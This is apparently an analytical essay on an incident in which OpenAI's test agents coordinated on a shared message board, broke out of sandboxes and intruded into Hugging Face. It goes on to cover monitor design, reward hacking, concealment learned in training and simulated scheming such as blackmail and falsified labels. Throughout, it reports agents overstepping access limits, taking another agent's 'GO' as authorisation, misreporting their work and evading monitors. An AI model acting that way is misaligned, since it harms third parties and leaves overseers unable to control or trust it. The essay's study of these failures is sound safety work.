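Greenblatt, of the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, and two METR staff members worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, mostly very long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. Their counts of the agents' reasoning and goals are therefore rough.

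### Eight weeks of warning signs

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping the run was not required |
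| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the software store | Staff revoked credentials and rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of identities at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
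| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident |

OpenAI's staff had three chances to understand the problem before the intrusion, but different people knew different parts of it. On 27 June, responders linked the port sweep, in which a program checks machines for open connections, to agents that were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or why it mattered that agents were communicating. They treated the outage as a compromise of one piece of software. Rebuilding the store erased the messages but did not change the agents' reasons for writing them.

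The repair kept agents off the internet only briefly. The first of the runs Greenblatt studied started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet about three hours later.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to sort security signals and credits the correlation of several signals with exposing the break-in, but that correlation came late. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face acknowledged in its technical report of 27 July, *Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, that several layers of its security had produced signals during the attack, but no one had connected them or raised their severity enough. The busiest part of the attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

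OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public announcement. It says it got in touch as a worried customer on 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July. The alert on 19 July was about agents misusing accounts inside OpenAI's own network. Staff who followed it up found credentials belonging to Hugging Face and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which helped show that both investigations concerned the same agents.

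### A shared credential and a sandbox that failed

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the software store. OpenAI had meant the agents only to install software, but the credential also let them write files, so they could build their first message board without breaking anything. A read-only credential would probably have prevented that board. Sharing a credential also makes it harder to tell from the logs which agent did what.

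OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the outage, but on 8 July an agent started a second board. According to Greenblatt, this required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. OpenAI had narrowed the agents' access, but they could still leave marks that other agents could read. An administrator checking each agent's permissions separately could easily miss the danger, which came from what the agents could do together.

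Access can also outlast the agents that gained it. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator rights. Stopping the earlier agents would not have been enough without a search for what they had left.

According to noze, a provisioning error had given one shared Hugging Face account administrator rights over several internal clusters, so a single stolen credential was enough to access all of them. Like SaaStr and PocketOS, Hugging Face had failed to apply least privilege, and tighter permissions would have contained the intrusion.

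Isolation failed even though OpenAI had tested it. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents inside them could use the store, which could reach the internet to fetch packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the store's software. They were better at finding new attacks than the sandbox's designers had allowed for.

Persistence also mattered. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the message board, and some runs lasted for days. A sandbox that contains a model during a short trial may fail when the same model has a week and an unsolvable task.

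The store was a weak service that undermined several protections at once, because it was a source of software, a route to the internet and a place to leave messages. If two controls each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, both will fail one time in a hundred. If both depend on the same service, they may fail together one time in ten. OpenAI now runs high-risk work in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with one layer of network restrictions around the sandbox and another around the cluster that contains it.

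### Alerts with an innocent explanation

OpenAI's security alerts worked better than the outcome suggests. Alerts about the port sweep, the outage and the misused identities all pointed to real misconduct. Security teams use such alerts mainly to find hostile intruders, but here the alerts also flagged agents that were trying to pass a test. This is evidence that controls built for malice can detect an agent without malice.

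The alerts worked better than the human response to them. During a hacking test, a port sweep can look like part of the assignment. The staff who investigated on 27 June correctly traced the activity to an authorised test, but that didn't establish that it was within the test's limits. OpenAI hasn't published their reasons for letting the run continue, so it's only a guess that the authorisation reassured them. They may also have been used to false alarms. They would probably have been less patient with a port sweep from an unknown person's account.

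The delay on 19 July between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs also gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Three minutes before staff began stopping the runs, an agent solved its assigned challenge in the intended way.

These agents were also very conspicuous. They wrote so much to the software store that it stopped working, and noze reports recovering about 17,600 actions from the Hugging Face intrusion, which spanned four and a half days. A scheming agent that wanted one credential for later use would not need to crash anything. The alerts are therefore good evidence that ordinary security tools can detect noisy agents, whatever their motives, but weak evidence that they can detect quiet ones.

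### Monitors that were not running

Before the incident, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but they didn't run on these tests. OpenAI says if its current monitors had been running, they would have caught the early activity and paged security staff more than a day before the breach. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so the alert would have come by early on 10 July. By then the agents had internet access and a busy message board, but had not entered Hugging Face's systems.

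The claim is plausible because many agents wrote down what was wrong with their plans, so a monitor that reads those notes has little to infer. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added that its goal was the solution.

Still, this is a weaker result than catching the agents at the time would have been. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made the assessment. While reviewing old transcripts, it had specifically made its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, which probably makes the result look better. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this tuning is in the system it now uses, or what an unchanged version from early July would have caught.

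It also gives no false-positive rate. Tens of thousands of agents were taking hacking tests, and a monitor that flagged every one of them would also have paged staff in time. Readers can't judge the real monitor unless OpenAI reports how many alerts the monitor raises on the other runs at the same settings. Staff who receive hundreds of pages a day might treat the important one as they treated the port sweep.

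Paging staff would not have stopped the agents by itself either. If the monitor was certain to raise the alarm but staff had only a 50% chance of deciding to stop the run, the chance of preventing the intrusion would have been 50%. The retrospective test measures only the monitor's performance, and the failure on 27 June was human.

OpenAI may have some live evidence that it hasn't reported. In later reviews, it found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI says it was monitoring many of its training runs before the incident, but hasn't said whether this was one of them. If it was, either the monitoring missed the trend or it didn't lead anyone to act. Greenblatt can't settle this because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its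 safeguards from the investigation.

OpenAI similarly tested Auto-review, its monitor for Codex, on recorded sessions. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. Customers were already using Auto-review, so hindsight may have influenced this result less. But OpenAI chose sessions it knew were part of the incident, so this test didn't count false alarms either.

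OpenAI says the classifiers it uses to block dangerous hacking by customers would have flagged work on ExploitGym as unsafe, presumably including the work it wanted the agents to do. They might well have prevented the intrusion, but only by making the test impossible to run. A company that needs agents to do security work needs controls that block forbidden attacks but allow permitted ones.

### A hundredfold fall

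OpenAI also tested whether its agents would have behaved better under the conditions customers get. Its new test measures how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. With the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products, the rate "can drop over 100x" compared with the simpler prompts it uses to test research models.

This measures what agents attempt, whereas the monitors' results concern what a control catches. It fits Qu and colleagues' finding that the product around a model can affect the rate of overreach more than the model itself does. It also suggests that companies shouldn't assume a model that behaves well in a finished product will do so in an internal experiment with a bare prompt.

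The figure is hard to interpret further. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives no counts, and "can drop" suggests a favourable case rather than an average. Its technical report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT setup in one place and the Codex setup in another. The report doesn't name the tested model, which may not be the one that drove the intrusion, because OpenAI stopped all use of that model on 25 July.

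Even a real hundredfold fall might not prevent an incident when so many agents run at once. If each of *n* agents independently has a chance *p* of compromising infrastructure, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and the better setup cuts *p* from 1% to 0.01%. The expected number of offenders falls from 200 to 2, but the chance of at least one is still about 86%. The formula also assumes that agents offend independently, which is no longer true once they can recruit one another. One agent started the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 others were using it. A better setup would presumably also leave fewer agents willing to join, so the damage should fall even if the first offence still happens.

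### The 30-minute rule

The most important change to OpenAI's procedures is that the people it pages after the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, the test continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI also now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something of concern.

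On 11 July, a response within an hour might have come too late to keep Hugging Face's production credentials secret, but early enough to prevent most of the damage. Agents posted the credentials on the message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from Hugging Face's servers, and needed another eleven hours to run their own commands on those servers. The same response time would have been much too slow to save PocketOS's database.

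The rule depends on what staff count as a false positive. The responders in June had correctly traced the port sweep to an authorised test, and someone could dismiss a similar alert for the same reason today. As OpenAI describes it, the rule covers alerts from the monitors that read agents' reasoning, but the port sweep set off a separate security tool. OpenAI is writing more specific triggers, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. It also plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

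OpenAI has also widened its monitoring. It now requires monitors that read the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing, and whenever its more capable Astra models use tools for any other work. It is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for success, for two weeks while it made some of these changes. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

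These changes address the gaps the incident exposed, particularly the missing monitors and the unclear authority to stop a run. Neither of OpenAI's August accounts gives a catch rate or false-positive rate for the new arrangements.

### Overeager, scheming or neither

Whether these agents were overeager depends on how one describes their goal. If the goal was to pass the test, they pursued it relentlessly. But the instructions told them to use one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' ability, and cheating makes that measurement useless. A successful cheat would therefore have given OpenAI nothing it wanted, whereas a user whose agent deletes too many branches still gets a tidier repository.

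OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a good score in a way its developers didn't intend. The independent findings on motive support this. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, 97 showed an interest in the scorer or its code, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. An agent could have several motives, and Greenblatt and the METR investigators didn't check the classifications in detail.

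The agents could have cheated without the attack. Within hours of starting the main message board, they had worked out how to generate the secret strings. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the strings and passed.

The agents generally knew that Hugging Face lay outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking Hugging Face anyway. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, though no human had approved anything. Agents that accept permission from one another can bypass a requirement for human approval without intending to deceive a person.

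Few agents refused. One described the attack as "clearly unethical" and wrote that it would not take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. Of 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some hours, more than 90% joined the attack. Most of these agents had gone looking for a way around the test before they found the board, so the figure doesn't show how an ordinary agent would respond. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, including one that noted there was no user to tell, but none that tried.

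The intrusion comes close to the fairer comparison with human insiders, in which agents face tasks they can't complete within the rules. But the agents had no obvious way to stop and ask for help, so it wasn't a proper experiment. OpenAI is now training models to recognise broken tasks and either ask for clarification or stop.

The evidence for scheming is weaker. The investigators found that these agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although many aimed to alter records of their work to mislead the automatic scorer. The agents are probably closest to the misaligned model Carlsmith describes, which seeks a high score on its current task and has no longer-term plan.

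Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a model that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have given up little by helping. Others drifted from their assignments entirely and began collecting access that might be useful to the group. This is more worrying than ordinary overeagerness because the agents had adopted a goal that nobody at OpenAI had set, even if they made little effort to hide it from people.

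Willison calls the attack "accidental", which is fair in that nobody at OpenAI intended it, but the agents chose their targets deliberately. The distinction made no practical difference to Hugging Face, which cut off the agents on 13 July, a week before it learned whose they were.

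## Whether overeager agents stay open about what they do

The view that overeager agents are easy to catch assumes that they don't hide what they do. An agent that only tries to finish its user's task seems to have no reason to hide anything from that user, so a monitor or a person should be able to see when it oversteps.

An overeager agent can be expected to stay open about what it does only if hiding wouldn't help it finish and its training never rewarded it for hiding. For a control to catch it, the agent also has to be open where that control can see. Its user reads its messages, an automatic check may inspect its commands, and a monitor may read its chain of thought. A scheming agent has a reason to mislead all three, while an overeager agent has a reason to mislead only whichever one blocks its task. That is usually the automatic check, but it can be the user if success depends on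 what the user believes.

### Open with the user, evasive with the check

The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 made no attempt to hide its results when it broke out of its sandbox to post them on GitHub instead of Slack. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI soon closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

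The same model disguised a credential to get past a scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. It admitted this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

The model evaded a check without deceiving the user. Someone who read the whole record would find the model's admission, but a control that inspected only commands would have to detect the evasion from the disguised commands alone. Anthropic's auto mode has this limitation because its monitor never sees the agent's messages. This keeps false excuses from misleading the monitor, but it also hides true admissions. An admission also helps only if the monitor or user reads it in time, and someone who leaves an agent running overnight may read it only after the damage is done.

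Most of the evasion reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was also fairly open. One test began just after Auto-review, the monitor for OpenAI's coding agent, had refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying something similar. It exploited a gap in the monitor's setup in only 0.3% of runs. The newer GPT-6 Astra did neither. When the obstacle was an ordinary access error or warning, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Auto-review tells the agent not to try similar actions, which may explain why Sol obeyed its refusals more often than ordinary errors or warnings, though the two tests used different tasks.

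### From single actions to whole sessions

After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model and built a monitor that evaluates the whole session. Besides checking whether each action is acceptable, the monitor assesses what outcome the actions are leading towards, and it can pause the session and alert the user.

A persistent agent can get past a check that stops most single attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check blocks each forbidden attempt independently with 90% probability. An agent that tries once succeeds 10% of the time, while one that tries twenty times succeeds at least once in about 88% of sessions. A monitor that keeps a record of the first few refusals can stop the agent before its twentieth attempt.

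OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss low in severity. In one miss, the model started a second coding agent with its permission checks switched off, which the task didn't require. In another, it explored other running machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees.

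The third miss is harder to dismiss. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the monitor let it through. The command timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

OpenAI published no catch rate or false-positive rate for this test, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misconduct in the replays. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging but covers only what OpenAI noticed.

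### When the user gets a false report

An overeager agent can also deceive its user. The OpenAI system card attributes misalignment in coding mainly to overeagerness and to a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. It lists deceptive reports, careless destruction and attempts to get around restrictions among the results. An agent that can't make a test pass can report that the test passed, and a user who believes the report will treat the task as finished.

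OpenAI tested how honestly models reported their work on coding tasks chosen because they were likely to provoke dishonesty. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, and Sol failed to admit the tool was missing ten times as often as Astra. Neither test measured how often the models mislead people in ordinary use.

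OpenAI also ran a larger simulation that was closer to ordinary use. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' coding sessions, had each model continue them with simulated tools, and ran its misalignment monitor on the results. The monitor flagged low- or moderate-severity issues in 19.46% of Sol's tasks and 13.62% of Astra's. Typical low-severity issues were overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success. The monitor also raised higher-severity flags, 73 for Sol and 34 for Astra, for acts such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

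The monitor's highest level is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, which is close to scheming. The monitor has assigned that level only in false alarms or in tests with invented examples. OpenAI's records therefore contain no confirmed schemer to compare with the many agents in them that misreport their work.

Agents sometimes start reasoning honestly but reach a dishonest conclusion. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents that had to balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. In one scenario, two colleagues had each privately refused to work with a third. An agent recognised that a statement it was considering was false, then reasoned its way to "it's not a lie". This kind of motivated reasoning appeared in about half of the runs in which agents noticed the problem and still misdirected someone. A monitor that reads the whole trace can spot the change, but one that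 relies on the agent's final judgement will see only that the agent apparently believes it is being honest.

Clearer instructions can restore openness. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents faced a test that contradicted the written specification. Five of the seven models cheated in 88% of the relevant runs, often after deciding that the tests were "the source of truth". When the researchers added a sentence specifying which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. In 279 of these, the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The added sentence would probably have less effect on an agent with a hidden goal, because that agent already knows what its user wants.

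### How training can hide a shortcut

An agent can also become less open without deciding to hide anything. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

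During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the number then rose by 26%, as the signs in its solutions suggest. The shortcuts it discussed would fall from 888 to about 800, while those it didn't mention would rise from 112 to about 460. A monitor that caught all the discussed shortcuts, and only those, would show a drop of about 10% even though the total had risen by 26%.

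In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the accidental penalty probably caused the change in the affected run. That run was small and contributed to no released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite this result to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

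Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, gives a simple model of the incentives. Cheating earns a reward *v* and costs effort *k*. Training takes the reward away from a detected cheat with probability *p*. It detects open cheating with probability *d*₁ and concealed cheating with the lower probability *d*₂, and concealment costs an extra *c*. The average payoffs are

- open cheating: *v*(1 − *pd*₁) − *k*
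- concealed cheating: *v*(1 − *pd*₂) − *c* − *k*

An agent does better by concealing its cheating when the penalty it avoids, *vp*(*d*₁ − *d*₂), is greater than what it loses by concealing, *c*. Without a penalty, *p* is zero, so the agent always does better by cheating openly. An agent may therefore be open only because nobody has yet punished it for what it reveals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *v* is 1, *k* is 0.05, *c* is 0.1, *d*₁ is 0.9 and *d*₂ is 0.3. The agent earns 0.8 for honest work if the task is solvable, and nothing for giving up on an unsolvable task.

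| | Open cheating | Concealed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Every detected cheat loses its reward | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The penalty works on solvable tasks, where honest work now earns the most reward, but on unsolvable tasks it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating. The agent's aim doesn't change, and it doesn't need to reason about the penalty to behave differently, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward.

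In Hochberg's model, an agent would have no reason to cheat or to hide it if cheating earned nothing even when undetected, but to arrange that, a developer would already need a reliable way to recognise cheating. Developers could also reward an agent for reporting a problem. In the example, that reward would have to exceed 0.55, more than half the reward for completing the task, to compete with concealed cheating. A reward set too high would encourage agents to report difficult tasks instead of doing them.

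Avoiding Google's accident doesn't guarantee openness either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a common training penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, led models to cheat while their reasoning described honest work. The penalty wasn't aimed at their reasoning. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet during training Astra gained more control over what it writes there. Its reasoning is also less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

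This makes it harder to interpret the simulation in which Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73, because the monitor relied on their reasoning. To explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious acts at less than half the rate it caught Sol's. That seems unlikely for acts such as deleting cloud data, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can recognise from the action alone, but more plausible for misleading reports.

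Some models also behave differently depending on how likely they think they are to be caught. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader was. Such an agent behaves worse when it expects to get away with it, as a schemer would, but it may want only a good score on its current task.

### Overreach and deception in the same model

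In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it more often pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

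If overeager agents were reliably open about what they do, a model could overreach more without becoming less honest. Here overreach and dishonesty rose together, and they had fallen together between Sol and Astra. These are only two comparisons between related models, and the newspaper reports give no rates. Still, the evidence is a reason to doubt that developers can treat overreach as a separate problem that they can rely on seeing.

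### What simulated schemers can show

Most of the evidence on scheming comes from simulations. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment" in which 16 models worked as email agents at fictional companies. The researchers gave them harmless business goals, then let them discover that the company planned to replace them or had changed its aims. In some runs, models blackmailed an executive or leaked documents.

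The researchers had deliberately left few harmless ways to protect the goal. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. Models often wrote out their reasons for the harmful act, so a monitor that read their reasoning would have needed to infer little.

OpenAI and Apollo Research reported later that year that training could greatly reduce covert actions. They taught models to consult written principles against deception before acting, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained. The models also became better at recognising tests, so part of the fall may have come from models behaving better when they thought they were being tested.

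More recent simulations raise similar doubts. In tests reported in the OpenAI system card, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges after earlier attempts had failed, with internet access that seemed to be on by accident. Everything the model could reach was simulated. Astra attacked open-source projects outside its task and sometimes invented identities to deceive their developers. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

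Astra was more open with its user than with its targets. According to AISI, it tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. It lied to outsiders to complete its assignment, so under a strict definition its behavior was overreach rather than scheming.

Apollo tested for something closer to scheming. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained how inaccurate labels would harm AI welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld a correction. But it mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence for or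 against the model's alignment.

Simulated schemers may be easier to catch than real ones because researchers choose the opportunity to misbehave and know which file or label to check. The simulation also ends within hours or days, whereas a real schemer could wait months for a better chance. A monitor can catch an agent that writes "I should blackmail him" in its reasoning, but other schemers may not write their plans down.

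Agents in some tests may be harder to catch than agents in ordinary use, because the tests order them to avoid detection. No employer would give that order, and an agent under it may try harder to hide than one that has drifted into a hidden goal. When OpenAI instructed Astra in tests to evade monitoring or deliberately underperform, the model sometimes succeeded. Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if the model underperformed covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

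A model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence about how it would behave outside one. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly said that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then acted outside their limits. Astra's results are less alarming if it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake than if it can convince itself that real targets are fake.

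### Whether monitoring can be a lasting answer

The commentator Zvi welcomed OpenAI's decision to pause its long-running model, and he accepts monitoring as one layer of defence. But he rejects it as "a medium or long term solution" for models that keep looking for ways around their limits, because more capable models will find ways out that their developers haven't anticipated. Catching the attempts also doesn't remove the motive, and he doubts that the model broke out of its sandbox merely because it had forgotten an instruction.

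Zvi thinks developers have been "absurdly lucky" that models have revealed so much. If they train against each visible failure, they may teach the next model to hide its failures, and lose the warnings their approach depends on. Google's result shows that training can have this effect. He recommends permanently locking out a model that repeatedly tries to get around security, as a company would an employee who did the same. Where this happens often, he thinks the right response may be to abandon the training run and start again, though he concedes that this looks unreasonable by current standards.

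OpenAI argues that gradual deployment finds problems that no fixed set of tests can anticipate. Its existing tests missed both July failures, which it found during limited, monitored use, when it could still pause the model. It then built tests from those failures and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It says that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. If so, the process reduced bad attempts as well as catching them, but OpenAI gave no figures comparing how often the model made them before and after.

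Astra's results can support either side. In a test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI planted a second, forbidden way to obtain the answer. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI says it built no training environments to target this test, though it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to respect the limits of its task, or that developers watch for this kind of cheating. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

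*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to side with Zvi. If an agent is rewarded for success and penalized only when an imperfect monitor detects a violation, training can teach it to treat safety rules as obstacles. Further training may then make it better at evading the monitor. Extra training in good conduct may not help if the agent can distinguish it from task training. The argument depends on violations earning more reward than obedience, even after penalties, so a better monitor helps. But Baum expects developers will have to keep improving the monitor as agents improve.

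By September 2026, OpenAI had moved closer to this position. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment as the main safeguard against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. The system card adds that if monitoring becomes less effective at a similar rate in future models, OpenAI would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do in the meantime. OpenAI has continued to train and release models under stricter controls. It restarted the large training run it had paused on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's best evidence that a gradual approach can stop a dangerous model is its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. But its tests could detect that model's deception, and a model that deceived more skilfully would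 have scored better.
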